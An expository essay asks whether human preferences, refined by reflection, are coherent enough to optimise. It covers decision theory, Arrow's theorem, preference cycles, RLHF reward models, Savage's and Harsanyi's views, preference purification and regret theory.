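# Whether human preferences, elicited on reflection, are coherent enough to optimise

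## What preferences must be like before they can be optimised

In decision theory and economics, a preference is a comparison between options. Someone prefers x to y when they judge x more desirable or more worth choosing. Economists assess policies by people's preferences, and AI developers collect large numbers of preferences to train language models. In both cases, someone gathers comparisons and looks for the option that best satisfies them. The search fails when the comparisons are inconsistent, as they sometimes are.

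Take a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This pattern is a cycle, and it can arise in quite ordinary ways. One example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) takes from the philosopher Schumm, has three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. A shopper prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and she likes the other balls equally well. She prefers box 2 to box 3 on account of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 on account of the blue. Now ask her for the best box. Box 1 cannot be the best, since she would rather have box 3. Box 3 loses to box 2, and box 2 loses to box 1. Offer her any two boxes and she can choose without trouble, but with all three on the table her preferences do "not guide choice at all". (The example depends on small differences. She can tell the red balls in boxes 1 and 2 apart,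 yet she rates the red ball in box 3 level with both.)

### Completeness, transitivity and utility

A preference relation is the set of all "x is at least as good as y" judgements that a person or group makes about some options. If they judge x to be at least as good as y but not the reverse, they strictly prefer x. If they make both judgements, they are indifferent between x and y.

The two most important properties are completeness and transitivity. A person's preferences are complete if, for every two options, the person prefers one or ranks the two equal. They are transitive if, whenever the person ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, they rank x at least as high as z. Coherent preferences have both properties, so the options fit into one ranking, perhaps with ties.

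Coherence is necessary and sufficient for optimisation, at least when the options are finite in number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a utility function exists for a finite set of options if and only if the preference relation is complete and transitive. A utility function assigns each option a number so that u(x) is at least u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. If preferences are incomplete, there are two options of which neither is at least as good as the other. No two numbers can represent them, because one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other. If preferences form a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, then u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) larger than itself.

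A short proof of the other half of the result scores each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, itself included. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as everything y is at least as good as, so x's score is no lower than y's. If x is strictly better than y, its score is higher, because it also counts x itself, which y's score does not. The scores therefore put the options in the same order as the original ranking.

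These numbers show only the order of the options, so averaging them is meaningless. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of options with utilities 2 and 4, and another offers an even chance of options with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. But the 5 only means that an option is at the top of the list, so it could equally be 10. The second average would then be 5, and the second gamble would rank higher.

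John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 what else preferences need for averages to mean something. Their method uses gambles, which pay prizes with stated probabilities. For example, a person might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer them a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent between the gamble and a certain trip to Bangkok. If they become indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so Amsterdam can score 0, Bangkok 0.75 and Cardiff 1. Scores of 1, 4 and 5 would work equally well, because only the relative sizes of the gaps matter.

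Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person chooses as if maximising expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability, if and only if their preferences over gambles meet four conditions. The preferences must be complete and transitive. They must also be continuous, meaning that for any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between the better and the worse is exactly as good as the middle one. Finally, they must satisfy independence, meaning that if y is at least as good as x, replacing x with y as one prize in a larger gamble never makes the gamble worse.

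People whose preferences contain no cycles can still violate independence. In an example that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each side, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 to prefer the 34% chance of $2,400 as well. No expected-utility function fits both of the preferences these people report.

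We also can't simply add up different people's utilities, because the method sets each person's scale separately and gives the scales no common unit. Two travellers may agree on every gamble in the holiday example even though one would love to visit Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

Whether rational people must have coherent preferences is a separate and disputed question. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that someone with cyclic preferences would accept one by one, ending up with what they started with but less money. Completeness has fewer defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that anyone should have to compare teaching two more people to read with enabling two more people to reach sixty.

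### Cycles, noise, gaps and majorities

Three choices that form a circle do not show that a person's preferences are cyclic. People often choose differently when they face the same pair again, and some of this variation is random noise that does not reflect what they prefer. Noise alone can produce circles. Suppose someone ranks A above B above C, and on each pair independently picks the option they prefer nine times in ten. Their picks across the three pairs will form a circle 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, plus 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9). Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would form a circle 25% of the time. Someone whose preferences really are cyclic, like the shopper with her ornaments, should keep giving the same circular answers, which is why experimenters repeat their questions.

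Sometimes a person has no preference between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether they prefer the destruction of the pyramids in Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. This differs from a tie, in which the person has compared the two and found them equal. Some gaps in preference come from lack of knowledge or thought, and there may be exactly one way to fill them. Others could be filled in several ways, and nothing determines which. Some may be permanent, because the person cannot weigh the advantages of the options against each other. Most decision theorists tolerate gaps as long as the person could fill them without breaking transitivity.

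Gaps in a person's preferences are hard to see in data. Economists who define preference as whatever a person chooses make preferences complete by definition, since a person who must choose will choose something. An experiment or labelling task that allows only "first" or "second" as an answer has the same effect. The answer may be arbitrary, and arbitrary answers can form a cycle just as noisy ones can.

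A group's preferences can also form a circle when no member's preferences do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) works through the standard example, in which three voters rank three options and the group decides each pair by majority.

| Pair | Voter 1 (A, B, C) | Voter 2 (B, C, A) | Voter 3 (C, A, B) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, 2 to 1 |
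| B or C | B | B | C | B, 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, 2 to 1 |

A group voting by majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even when each voter has coherent preferences and a best option. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785, and it is now called the Condorcet paradox. The group has no best option, so if it votes in stages, the order of the votes decides the outcome. If A faces B first, A wins but then loses to C. If B faces C first, A wins in the end, and if C faces A first, B does. Whoever sets the agenda can secure any of these results by holding the desired option back until the last round.

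The majority cycle has the same structure as the ornament boxes, with voters in place of colours. A person who judges options by several criteria is like a small electorate, and the resemblance extends beyond this example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steedman and Krause proved in 1986 that no rule for combining a person's separate rankings (such as by cost or beauty) into an overall one can satisfy four plausible conditions and always produce a coherent result.

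### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps pairwise majority voting is simply a bad method. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking would do better, and set five conditions:

- The method accepts every possible combination of coherent individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking of the options, possibly with ties and never with a cycle.
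- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- There is no dictator, that is, no one person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows whatever the others prefer.
- The group's ranking of x against y depends only on how individuals rank x against y. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that once there are more than two options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second, as the three voters show. Methods that award points for each place in a voter's ranking avoid cycles but fail the fifth, independence. In the American presidential election of 2000, for example, independence would mean that voters' opinions of Nader could not affect the group's ranking of Gore against Bush. Critics attack this condition most often. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objects that Nader was relevant because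 he was on the ballot.

The theorem shows that no method meets Arrow's conditions for every combination of rankings that people might have. A proof of this kind cannot establish how often real groups have the combinations that cause problems. Arrow also allowed the method to use only the order in which each person ranks the options, not the strength of their preferences. Critics have tried to avoid the result by assuming that some combinations never occur or by collecting richer information. Weakening transitivity helps less. Allan Gibbard showed that if a group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be, Arrow's other conditions still give each member of some set of people a veto.

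### How pairwise judgements train a language model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method, RLHF, that uses people's comparisons as the target for training a language model. The method suits tasks with no correct answer. For example, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. A reader may well prefer one poem, but cannot mark either right or wrong.

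Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual procedure for training a language model on human preferences. Developers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and on examples of good answers. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any response to any prompt a single numerical score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

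To get from picks to numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a score s, and that the chance of an annotator picking x over y depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(y) − s(x)))

Equal scores give each option an even chance of being picked. A lead of 1 gives x a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same amount to every score does not change these chances. According to Lambert, developers build the scorer by taking a language model and adding a small final layer that outputs one number instead of a next word. Training then adjusts the scorer to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The penalty for each pick is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scorer gave it. If the scorer put the annotator's choice ahead by 1, the penalty is about 0.31, and if it put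 that choice behind by 1, the penalty is about 1.31.

A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot represent a cycle of preferences, for the same reason that a utility function cannot. If the model gives A better than even odds against B, then A has the higher score, so a cycle from A to B to C and back to A would require A's score to be higher than itself. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent the majority preferences of a group of annotators if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. The Bradley-Terry formula is stricter because it constrains percentages as well as order. If 73% of annotators pick A over B and 73% pick B over C, the formula requires that 88% pick A over C.

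Suppose the three voters in the table were annotators and A, B and C were responses. Two of the three would pick A over B, two would pick B over C, and two would pick C over A. The best fit to these picks gives all three responses the same score, so the reward model would predict an even split on every pair instead of the actual two-to-one split.

The formula also doesn't distinguish between different causes of a split. A two-to-one split could mean that every annotator wavers, or that two thirds firmly hold one view and the rest firmly hold the other. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy observations of a shared truth, which works well where people mostly agree. Lambert notes that even one annotator's preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row, while the training treats each label as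 independent of the last.

### What "on reflection" can mean

People's first answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of what they want. Philosophers who identify well-being with getting what one prefers usually mean a refined set of preferences rather than these first answers. The common proposal is to use the preferences people have "on reflection", which can mean at least three different things.

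In the narrowest sense, reflection means revising one's own choices after seeing that they conflict. An experimenter could show the shopper her three choices together and ask whether she wants to change any of them. She might decide that the blue balls hardly matter and drop her preference for box 3 over box 1, or she might see that her choices form a circle and keep them anyway. In this sense, a reflective preference is the one she holds after considering the options and any conflict among her choices. Researchers can observe this kind of reflection directly.

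"On reflection" can also mean what a person would want if fully informed. A patient may prefer one operation to another without knowing the recovery time for each, and might reverse the preference on finding out. Nobody is fully informed, so others have to estimate what the person would choose if they were, and that estimate is open to dispute in a way that a recorded revision is not. Full information also may not remove cycles, since the shopper already knows everything about the ornaments.

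For a group, reflection can mean discussion, and the reflective preference is whatever the group prefers afterwards. The three voters in the table each have a consistent ranking, so private revision gives them no reason to change anything. Discussion might still help, even without bringing them to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how with three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge. Papa bear ranks hot above warm above cold, Mama bear has the opposite ranking, and Baby bear likes warm best and cold least. They all see the options as points on one scale, and each likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. Majorities then rank warm first, hot second and cold last. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and preferences of this "single-peaked" form, majority voting always yields a ranking. The political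 scientist Miller suggested in 1992 that discussion can bring people's preferences into that form by getting them to agree on what a question is about.

### Four views of what to do

People who want to act on preferences disagree about what to do when the choices they collect do not form a ranking. Some regard inconsistent choices as mistakes and would ask people to reflect until their choices form a ranking worth optimising. Others hold that certain cycles and gaps are part of what people want, so removing them would misrepresent those people. A third group takes the choices as they are and computes the ranking or set of scores that fits them best. A fourth would do without a ranking and choose directly from the pairwise comparisons, picking at random among several options if necessary. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) takes this last approach.

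## The view that inconsistent choices are mistakes which reflection corrects

The best-known example of correcting inconsistent preferences by reflection comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who corrected his own. In May 1952 he went to a conference in Paris to present a theory of rational choice based on a few axioms, conditions he thought any rational person's preferences should meet. As Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Maurice Allais used a lunch break to ask Savage about two pairs of imaginary gambles, and Savage's answers broke one of the axioms. On reflection, Savage kept the axiom and changed one of his answers.

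### Savage's second thoughts

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, describes the two choices as follows:

- Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 pays $2,500,000 with a 10% chance, $500,000 with an 89% chance and nothing with a 1% chance.
- Gamble 3 pays $500,000 with an 11% chance and otherwise nothing. Gamble 4 pays $2,500,000 with a 10% chance and otherwise nothing.

Like many people, Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. In the first pair, the chance of a very large fortune did not seem worth even a small risk of ending up with nothing. In the second pair, the chances of winning were nearly the same, so he chose the larger prize.

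As in the version of Allais's problem with smaller prizes, no expected-utility function fits both preferences, but this doesn't show which one to give up. To decide, Savage imagined running all four gambles as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
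| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

On tickets 12 to 100, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. The choice within each pair therefore depends only on the first eleven tickets, where Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 2. Savage asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he still preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and now preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

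This reasoning relies on what Savage called the sure-thing principle. Suppose a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republican would win the next election, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win. Then he should buy it without waiting for the result. Savage's case differs slightly because Savage is indifferent on tickets 12 to 100, so his choice depends only on the other tickets.

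Savage wrote that in reversing his preference he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his first answers. He accepted that preferences are subjective and in one sense cannot be wrong, but he thought that in another sense they can be. His example was a man buying a car for $2,134.56. Adding a radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling. The man then reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and he realises his mistake.

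Allais's problem does not involve a cycle, but Savage thought that cycles could be corrected in the same way. Dietrich and colleagues quote a passage in which he considers being told that he prefers f to g, g to h, and h to f. This makes him uncomfortable in much the same way as learning that his beliefs contradict each other. When he compares the three preferences side by side, he finds it easy to reverse one, and he finds that at least one is "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more".

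Savage wrote that someone who deliberates thoroughly and still holds preferences that conflict with the sure-thing principle must abandon or modify the principle. Reflection can therefore count against the axioms as well as the choices. His method also deals only with conflicts. He assumed that a person can always compare two options, and Dietrich and colleagues leave open how, if at all, he would have handled a case where someone can't.

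Other theorists generalised from Savage's experience. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote in 1979 that decision makers normally correct inconsistent or intransitive preferences once they notice them, but often have no opportunity to notice. In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa defined a way of behaving as rational for someone if they don't wish to change it after seeing it analysed. By that definition, an inconsistent choice is a mistake only if the person who made it comes to agree that it was.

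### True preferences and discovered preferences

Savage reported only on himself, but the economist John Harsanyi wanted a rule for everybody, because he was a utilitarian who defined the good of society by what its members prefer. In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams 1982), he argued that only a person's own wants can be the ultimate test of what is good for that person. Yet he thought it absurd that others should have the same duty to satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as reasonable ones.

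Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences are those shown in behaviour, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi's theory counts only true preferences, and it excludes any that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they survive every correction, because he thought goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help hurt another. This exclusion is a moral judgement about which preferences deserve weight, rather than the correction of a mistake.

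In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi later wrote of "informed" preferences. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he believes it is the best treatment, but medicine A is better. Ron's informed preference is for A, since he would ask for it if he knew the medical facts. Drug addiction is a harder case because an addict has strong reasons to stop and also some reasons to continue. Harsanyi would accept whichever the addict chooses after careful reflection on the facts. Someone who decides to stop and seeks medical help has an informed preference for stopping, even if they keep giving in to the urge.

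Harsanyi assumed that these preferences are coherent. He needed them to be, because his theory uses each person's utility function, and preferences with cycles or gaps do not have one. Knowing the facts about pneumonia corrects Ron's choice because Ron already wants to recover and is mistaken only about how. The shopper with the ornament boxes has no false belief to correct, so reflection could remove her cycle only through careful reasoning, and Harsanyi does not describe reasoning that would do so. He also acknowledged that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly.

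The economist Charles Plott set out the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that every individual has coherent preferences but may not act on them at first. In an unfamiliar task, people make impulsive or biased choices. With enough experience, and enough at stake, they discover what they want and their choices become stable, a process that researchers can observe. On this view, psychology is needed only to explain departures from the pattern that theories of rational choice predict.

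Plott's claim is stronger than Harsanyi's in one respect, since Plott holds that people have coherent preferences from the start and need only discover them. It is also easier to test, because if he is right, inconsistencies should fade as people repeat a task and experience the results. The process works best for choices that people make often, such as buying groceries. Few people choose a career or a cancer treatment often enough to learn from the results.

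### Recovering preferences from flawed choices

Some behavioural economists try to infer from people's actual choices what those people would have chosen without error, rather than waiting for them to correct themselves. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) survey these attempts in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They take the term "preference purification" from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

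One experiment shows the kind of inconsistency that purification is supposed to correct. Kahneman and two colleagues gave some students a mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Students in both groups would leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Someone who matched the median in both roles would refuse to sell the mug for $5 but would choose $5 over the mug.

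In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a bad decision as one that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They want policies to make people better off "as judged by themselves", so the standard has to be what each person would have chosen without these failings. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a more cautious method, which sets aside choices people made when something impaired their attention or their ability to process information. If the remaining choices between two options still depend on how the options are presented, the method leaves those options unranked.

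Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker construct preferences in a way that guarantees coherence. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's earlier, inconsistent survey answers. The doctor fits a model in which people treat a probability p as if it were some other number w(p) and give extra weight to losses. This model can reproduce Allais's pattern, in which going from a 99% to a 100% chance of winning at least $500,000 feels like a bigger improvement than going from 10% to 11%, by making w(1) − w(0.99) larger than w(0.11) − w(0.10). The doctor then replaces each w(p) with p, which makes both differences 0.01, and removes the extra weight on losses. This leaves an expected-utility function, whose ranking is complete and transitive whatever the patient's answers were.

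Some corrections of this sort are hard to dispute. Infante and colleagues mention energy markets in which several suppliers sell the same product under different, complicated tariffs. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest. It is reasonable to say that they wanted to pay less and made a mistake, because price ranks the tariffs independently of anyone's judgement, whereas mugs and Savage's gambles have no such ranking.

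### Better-informed selves

Philosophers have developed similar ideas in theories of what is good for a person. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires one by one. The person brings all the relevant information to mind, vividly, repeatedly and at the moments when it matters, without anyone praising or pressing them. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, and he counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process. In an example from Harsanyi, someone dislikes a stranger whose accent recalls a bad teacher from years ago. That dislike might not survive Brandt's test, since it should fade once the person sees clearly where it comes from.

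Desires can survive this test and still conflict with one another. A person might keep well-informed desires for both adventure and security and have no settled way to trade one off against the other. Brandt himself thought it was difficult to base a person's good on satisfying desires, because desires change over a lifetime. Harsanyi answered that a theory can restrict itself to the informed preferences a person has now. This avoids conflicts between past and present preferences, but not conflicts among present ones.

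Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines an advisor, Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning about means to ends. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, and on Railton's account that is what is good for Lonnie. The account relies on what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, rather than what he would want for himself, because a perfectly informed person has different needs. Lonnie may need a guidebook, for example, that Lonnie-Plus has no use for.

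Railton's theory gives an answer only where the advisor has a definite preference. Lonnie's case is easy because dehydration has a known remedy. If Lonnie had to choose between two careers, his advisor, Lonnie-Plus, would know how each would turn out but might still be unable to rank them. Avoiding errors about means and ends does not settle how much weight each end deserves. Railton's account can therefore rank every option only if the advisor's preferences are coherent, which the definition of the advisor does not guarantee.

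Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) concerns what goal to give an artificial intelligence powerful enough to reshape the world. He starts with a person who wants a diamond and picks box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. In a sense, this person wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea to humanity as a whole. The machine would predict what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be and had grown up further together, and it would act on those wishes only where they agree.

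Yudkowsky expected the predictions to fail in some places. He used "muddle" for wishes that contradict each other within one person, which would include a cycle, and "spread" for cases in which the prediction could go many ways. Either one weakens the case for acting. Agreement also depends on more than numbers, since he suggested that a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference held by 10%. If the three voters in the Condorcet paradox kept their rankings after thinking longer, the machine would have no agreed wish to act on. Yudkowsky hoped that people's extended wishes would agree on enough to be useful, but his proposal does not require them to agree on everything.

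### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that preference purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The inner agent has coherent preferences, which economists try to recover from choices that the shell has distorted. Their reply to Hausman, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), makes clear that nobody holds that such an agent literally exists. They argue that purification works only if people are like this, and that psychology gives no reason to think so.

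Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden imagine Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with perfect intelligence, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not determine which is better overall, and there is no known rule of reasoning for weighing one against the other. If the facts don't settle it, SuperReasoner makes no error by taking whatever is at the front. Joe's choices would then still depend on the position of the food, even after every flaw in his reasoning was removed.

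A common defence of purification divides the mind into a fast, automatic system that makes errors and a slow, reflective one that corrects them. Infante and colleagues reply that the slow system evolved later and seems to help the fast one with difficult problems. Psychologists have not shown that it can produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

This criticism applies to Savage's example too. Dietrich and colleagues look for the mistake in his first answers and find none of the usual kinds. He knew every prize and probability, and he did not lack self-control. The percentages drew his attention to the small difference between a 90% and an 89% chance of winning nothing. The ticket table drew it to ticket 1, where one gamble pays $500,000 and the other nothing. Savage trusted the table, understandably, since his theory describes choices in that form. Another person could agree with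 every step of Savage's argument and prefer Gamble 3 as a result, while still instinctively preferring Gamble 4. The argument does not determine which preference they will give up, or prevent the old one from returning when they see the percentages again.

Hausman answered that purification needs no inner agent, because ordinary facts about a person are often enough. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Then it is fair to say that he would choose fruit if he were fully rational. Infante and colleagues reply that Joe also values small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets eating cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy some. Asking him which regret reflects what he really wants does not help if his answer also depends on where he is.

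Defenders can also give up the claim about psychology and treat coherence purely as a standard. A person's corrected preferences are then those of the most similar person whose attitudes are all consistent, regardless of how anyone might arrive at them. This avoids assuming an inner agent, but it often doesn't give a single answer. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, reversing any one of these preferences produces a ranking, with a different option at the top in each case. Unless the person's other attitudes count against one of the preferences, all three rankings are equally close to the original preferences.

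The objection is strongest against the claim that people have coherent preferences before they reflect, which Plott holds and purification assumes. It is weaker against Savage, who carried out the reflection and reported the result, and against Yudkowsky, who planned for cases in which there is no coherent result. Harsanyi and Railton fall in between. They can say what a better-informed person would want when the facts settle the matter, but SuperReasoner shows how facts and careful reasoning could fail to put the options in order.

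### What people should do when shown a cycle

If inconsistent choices are mistakes, people who are shown their own cycle should react as Savage did. They should recognise the conflict, give up at least one of the three preferences and end up with a ranking. The change should also last, so that the cycle does not return when they answer the original questions again a week later.

The view predicts more than that reflection will break the cycle, which a coin toss could also do. If a shared error produced the cycle, people who start with the same cycle should usually reverse the same preference and give similar reasons, such as a drawback they had overlooked. A person who works through the conflict twice, starting from a different pair of options each time, should reach the same ranking both times. If people with the same cycle divide evenly among the three possible reversals and cannot say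 why they chose theirs, reflection has created a ranking for each of them rather than uncovered one that already existed.

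## The view that some cycles and gaps belong to what people want

The shopper with the ornament boxes might keep all three of her choices even after seeing that they form a cycle. If inconsistent choices are mistakes, she is keeping a mistake. But some economists and philosophers think her choices may accurately reflect what she wants. In that case, anyone who makes her preferences consistent is replacing them with different ones.

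### Regret

In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed that people care about both what they get and what they would have got by choosing differently. Winning $10 is pleasant if the other gamble would have paid nothing, and annoying if it would have paid $20. Someone who expects to feel this way has a reason to compare two gambles outcome by outcome instead of scoring each one separately.

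This can produce a cycle. Suppose that the roll of a die decides what three gambles pay:

| | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $20 | $10 | $0 |
| Gamble B | $0 | $20 | $10 |
| Gamble C | $10 | $0 | $20 |

Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, sets out the rule that regret theory uses. A function Φ(x, y) gives the net advantage of receiving x when the other gamble would have paid y, and Φ(y, x) is the same number with a minus sign. The chooser multiplies the advantage in each state by the probability of that state, adds up the results, and takes the first gamble if the total is positive. The theory also assumes regret aversion. For any three prizes x > y > z, this means that

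Φ(x, z) > Φ(x, y) + Φ(y, z)

In words, one large gap between prizes counts for more than the two smaller gaps that make it up combined. Squaring each gap is one way to meet this condition. A $20 gap then counts for 400, while the two $10 gaps that make it up count for 100 each.

Between A and B, A is $20 ahead on a roll of 1 or 2 and $10 behind otherwise. The total is (400 − 100 − 100) / 3, or about 67, so the chooser takes A. By the same calculation, the chooser takes B over C, because B is $20 ahead on a 3 or 4 and $10 behind otherwise, and takes C over A, because C is $20 ahead on a 5 or 6 and $10 behind otherwise. These preferences form a cycle, and the chooser reached them by applying one rule correctly each time.

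Someone who maximised expected utility would be indifferent between all three, because each gamble gives an equal chance of $20, $10 and nothing. Expected utility is the special case of regret theory in which Φ(x, y) is u(x) − u(y). The large gap is then the sum of the two small ones, so every total is zero.

Some people do choose in the way regret theory allows. Humphrey reports an experiment by Starmer and Sugden with three options: a 30% chance of £18, a 60% chance of £8, and £4 for certain. Regret aversion allows a cycle in only one direction, with people preferring the £8 gamble to the £18 gamble, the certain £4 to the £8 gamble, and the £18 gamble to the certain £4. About 12% of participants chose this way, and about 2% formed the opposite cycle. When the layout made it harder to compare the gambles state by state, cycles in the predicted direction became less common, and for some prizes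 the difference between the two directions disappeared. Humphrey's own experiment controlled for another possible cause, the habit of overrating a prize that appears twice in a table, and still found cycles. He concluded that both regret and the presentation of the problem contribute to them. This only partly supports the idea that the cycles are part of what people want, since a considered wish to avoid regret should not depend much on the layout of a table.

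The philosopher John Broome has replied that people can have these feelings without having cyclic preferences. In his example, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. The cycle disappears if we describe the options more finely. Staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down mountaineering but not if he has turned down Rome, so it counts as two options, and Maurice can rank all four. In the same way, $10 with regret is a different outcome from $10 without it.

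But this method can remove any cycle. The shopper could say that box 1 next to box 2 is a different option from box 1 next to box 3. If every choice involves new options, no set of choices can violate transitivity. Broome therefore allows two outcomes to count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might pass this test, but the position of a box on a table would not. Transitivity then rules out some sets of preferences again, but someone has to judge which differences are worth caring about before anyone can say whether a person's preferences form a cycle.

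Finer descriptions also make pairwise choices less informative. If A chosen over B is a different option from A chosen over C, neither choice establishes what the person would want if all three gambles were available. Loomes and Sugden address this problem in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* by extending the rule to larger sets of options, so that someone with cyclic pairwise preferences can still make a choice and avoid being money-pumped.

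### Long chains of small steps

In 1993 the philosopher Stuart Rachels devised a cycle that does not involve regret or chance. Larry Temkin has developed arguments of this kind, known as spectrum arguments, ever since. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, begins with two questions he asks audiences. The first is whether it would be better to have a pain for a given time or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. Almost everybody picks the shorter pain.

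The second question is a choice between two very long lives. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, followed by a pill that wipes out the memory. The other has sixteen mosquito bites a month and no torture. Almost everybody picks the life without torture, however long the two lives last. Temkin estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked give the usual answer to each question.

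The two answers conflict if preferences are transitive. According to the first answer, a life with two years of torture is better than a life with slightly milder pain for four years, which is better than a life with still milder pain for eight years, and so on. The last life in the chain is enormously long, and for most of it the pain is no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month. By transitivity, the life with torture is better than the life with the extra bites, but according to the second answer it is much worse.

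According to Temkin, cycles arise because people use different standards for different pairs. When two pains are nearly equal in intensity, people roughly multiply intensity by duration, so they judge the longer pain worse. They do not multiply when comparing torture with mosquito bites, because torture ruins a life and mosquito bites do not, however many there are. Rachels (1998) similarly holds that pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind. If each life had a fixed amount of goodness, lives could be ranked by that amount and no cycle could arise. On what Temkin calls the essentially comparative view, a life has no such amount, because the considerations that matter depend on what we compare it with.

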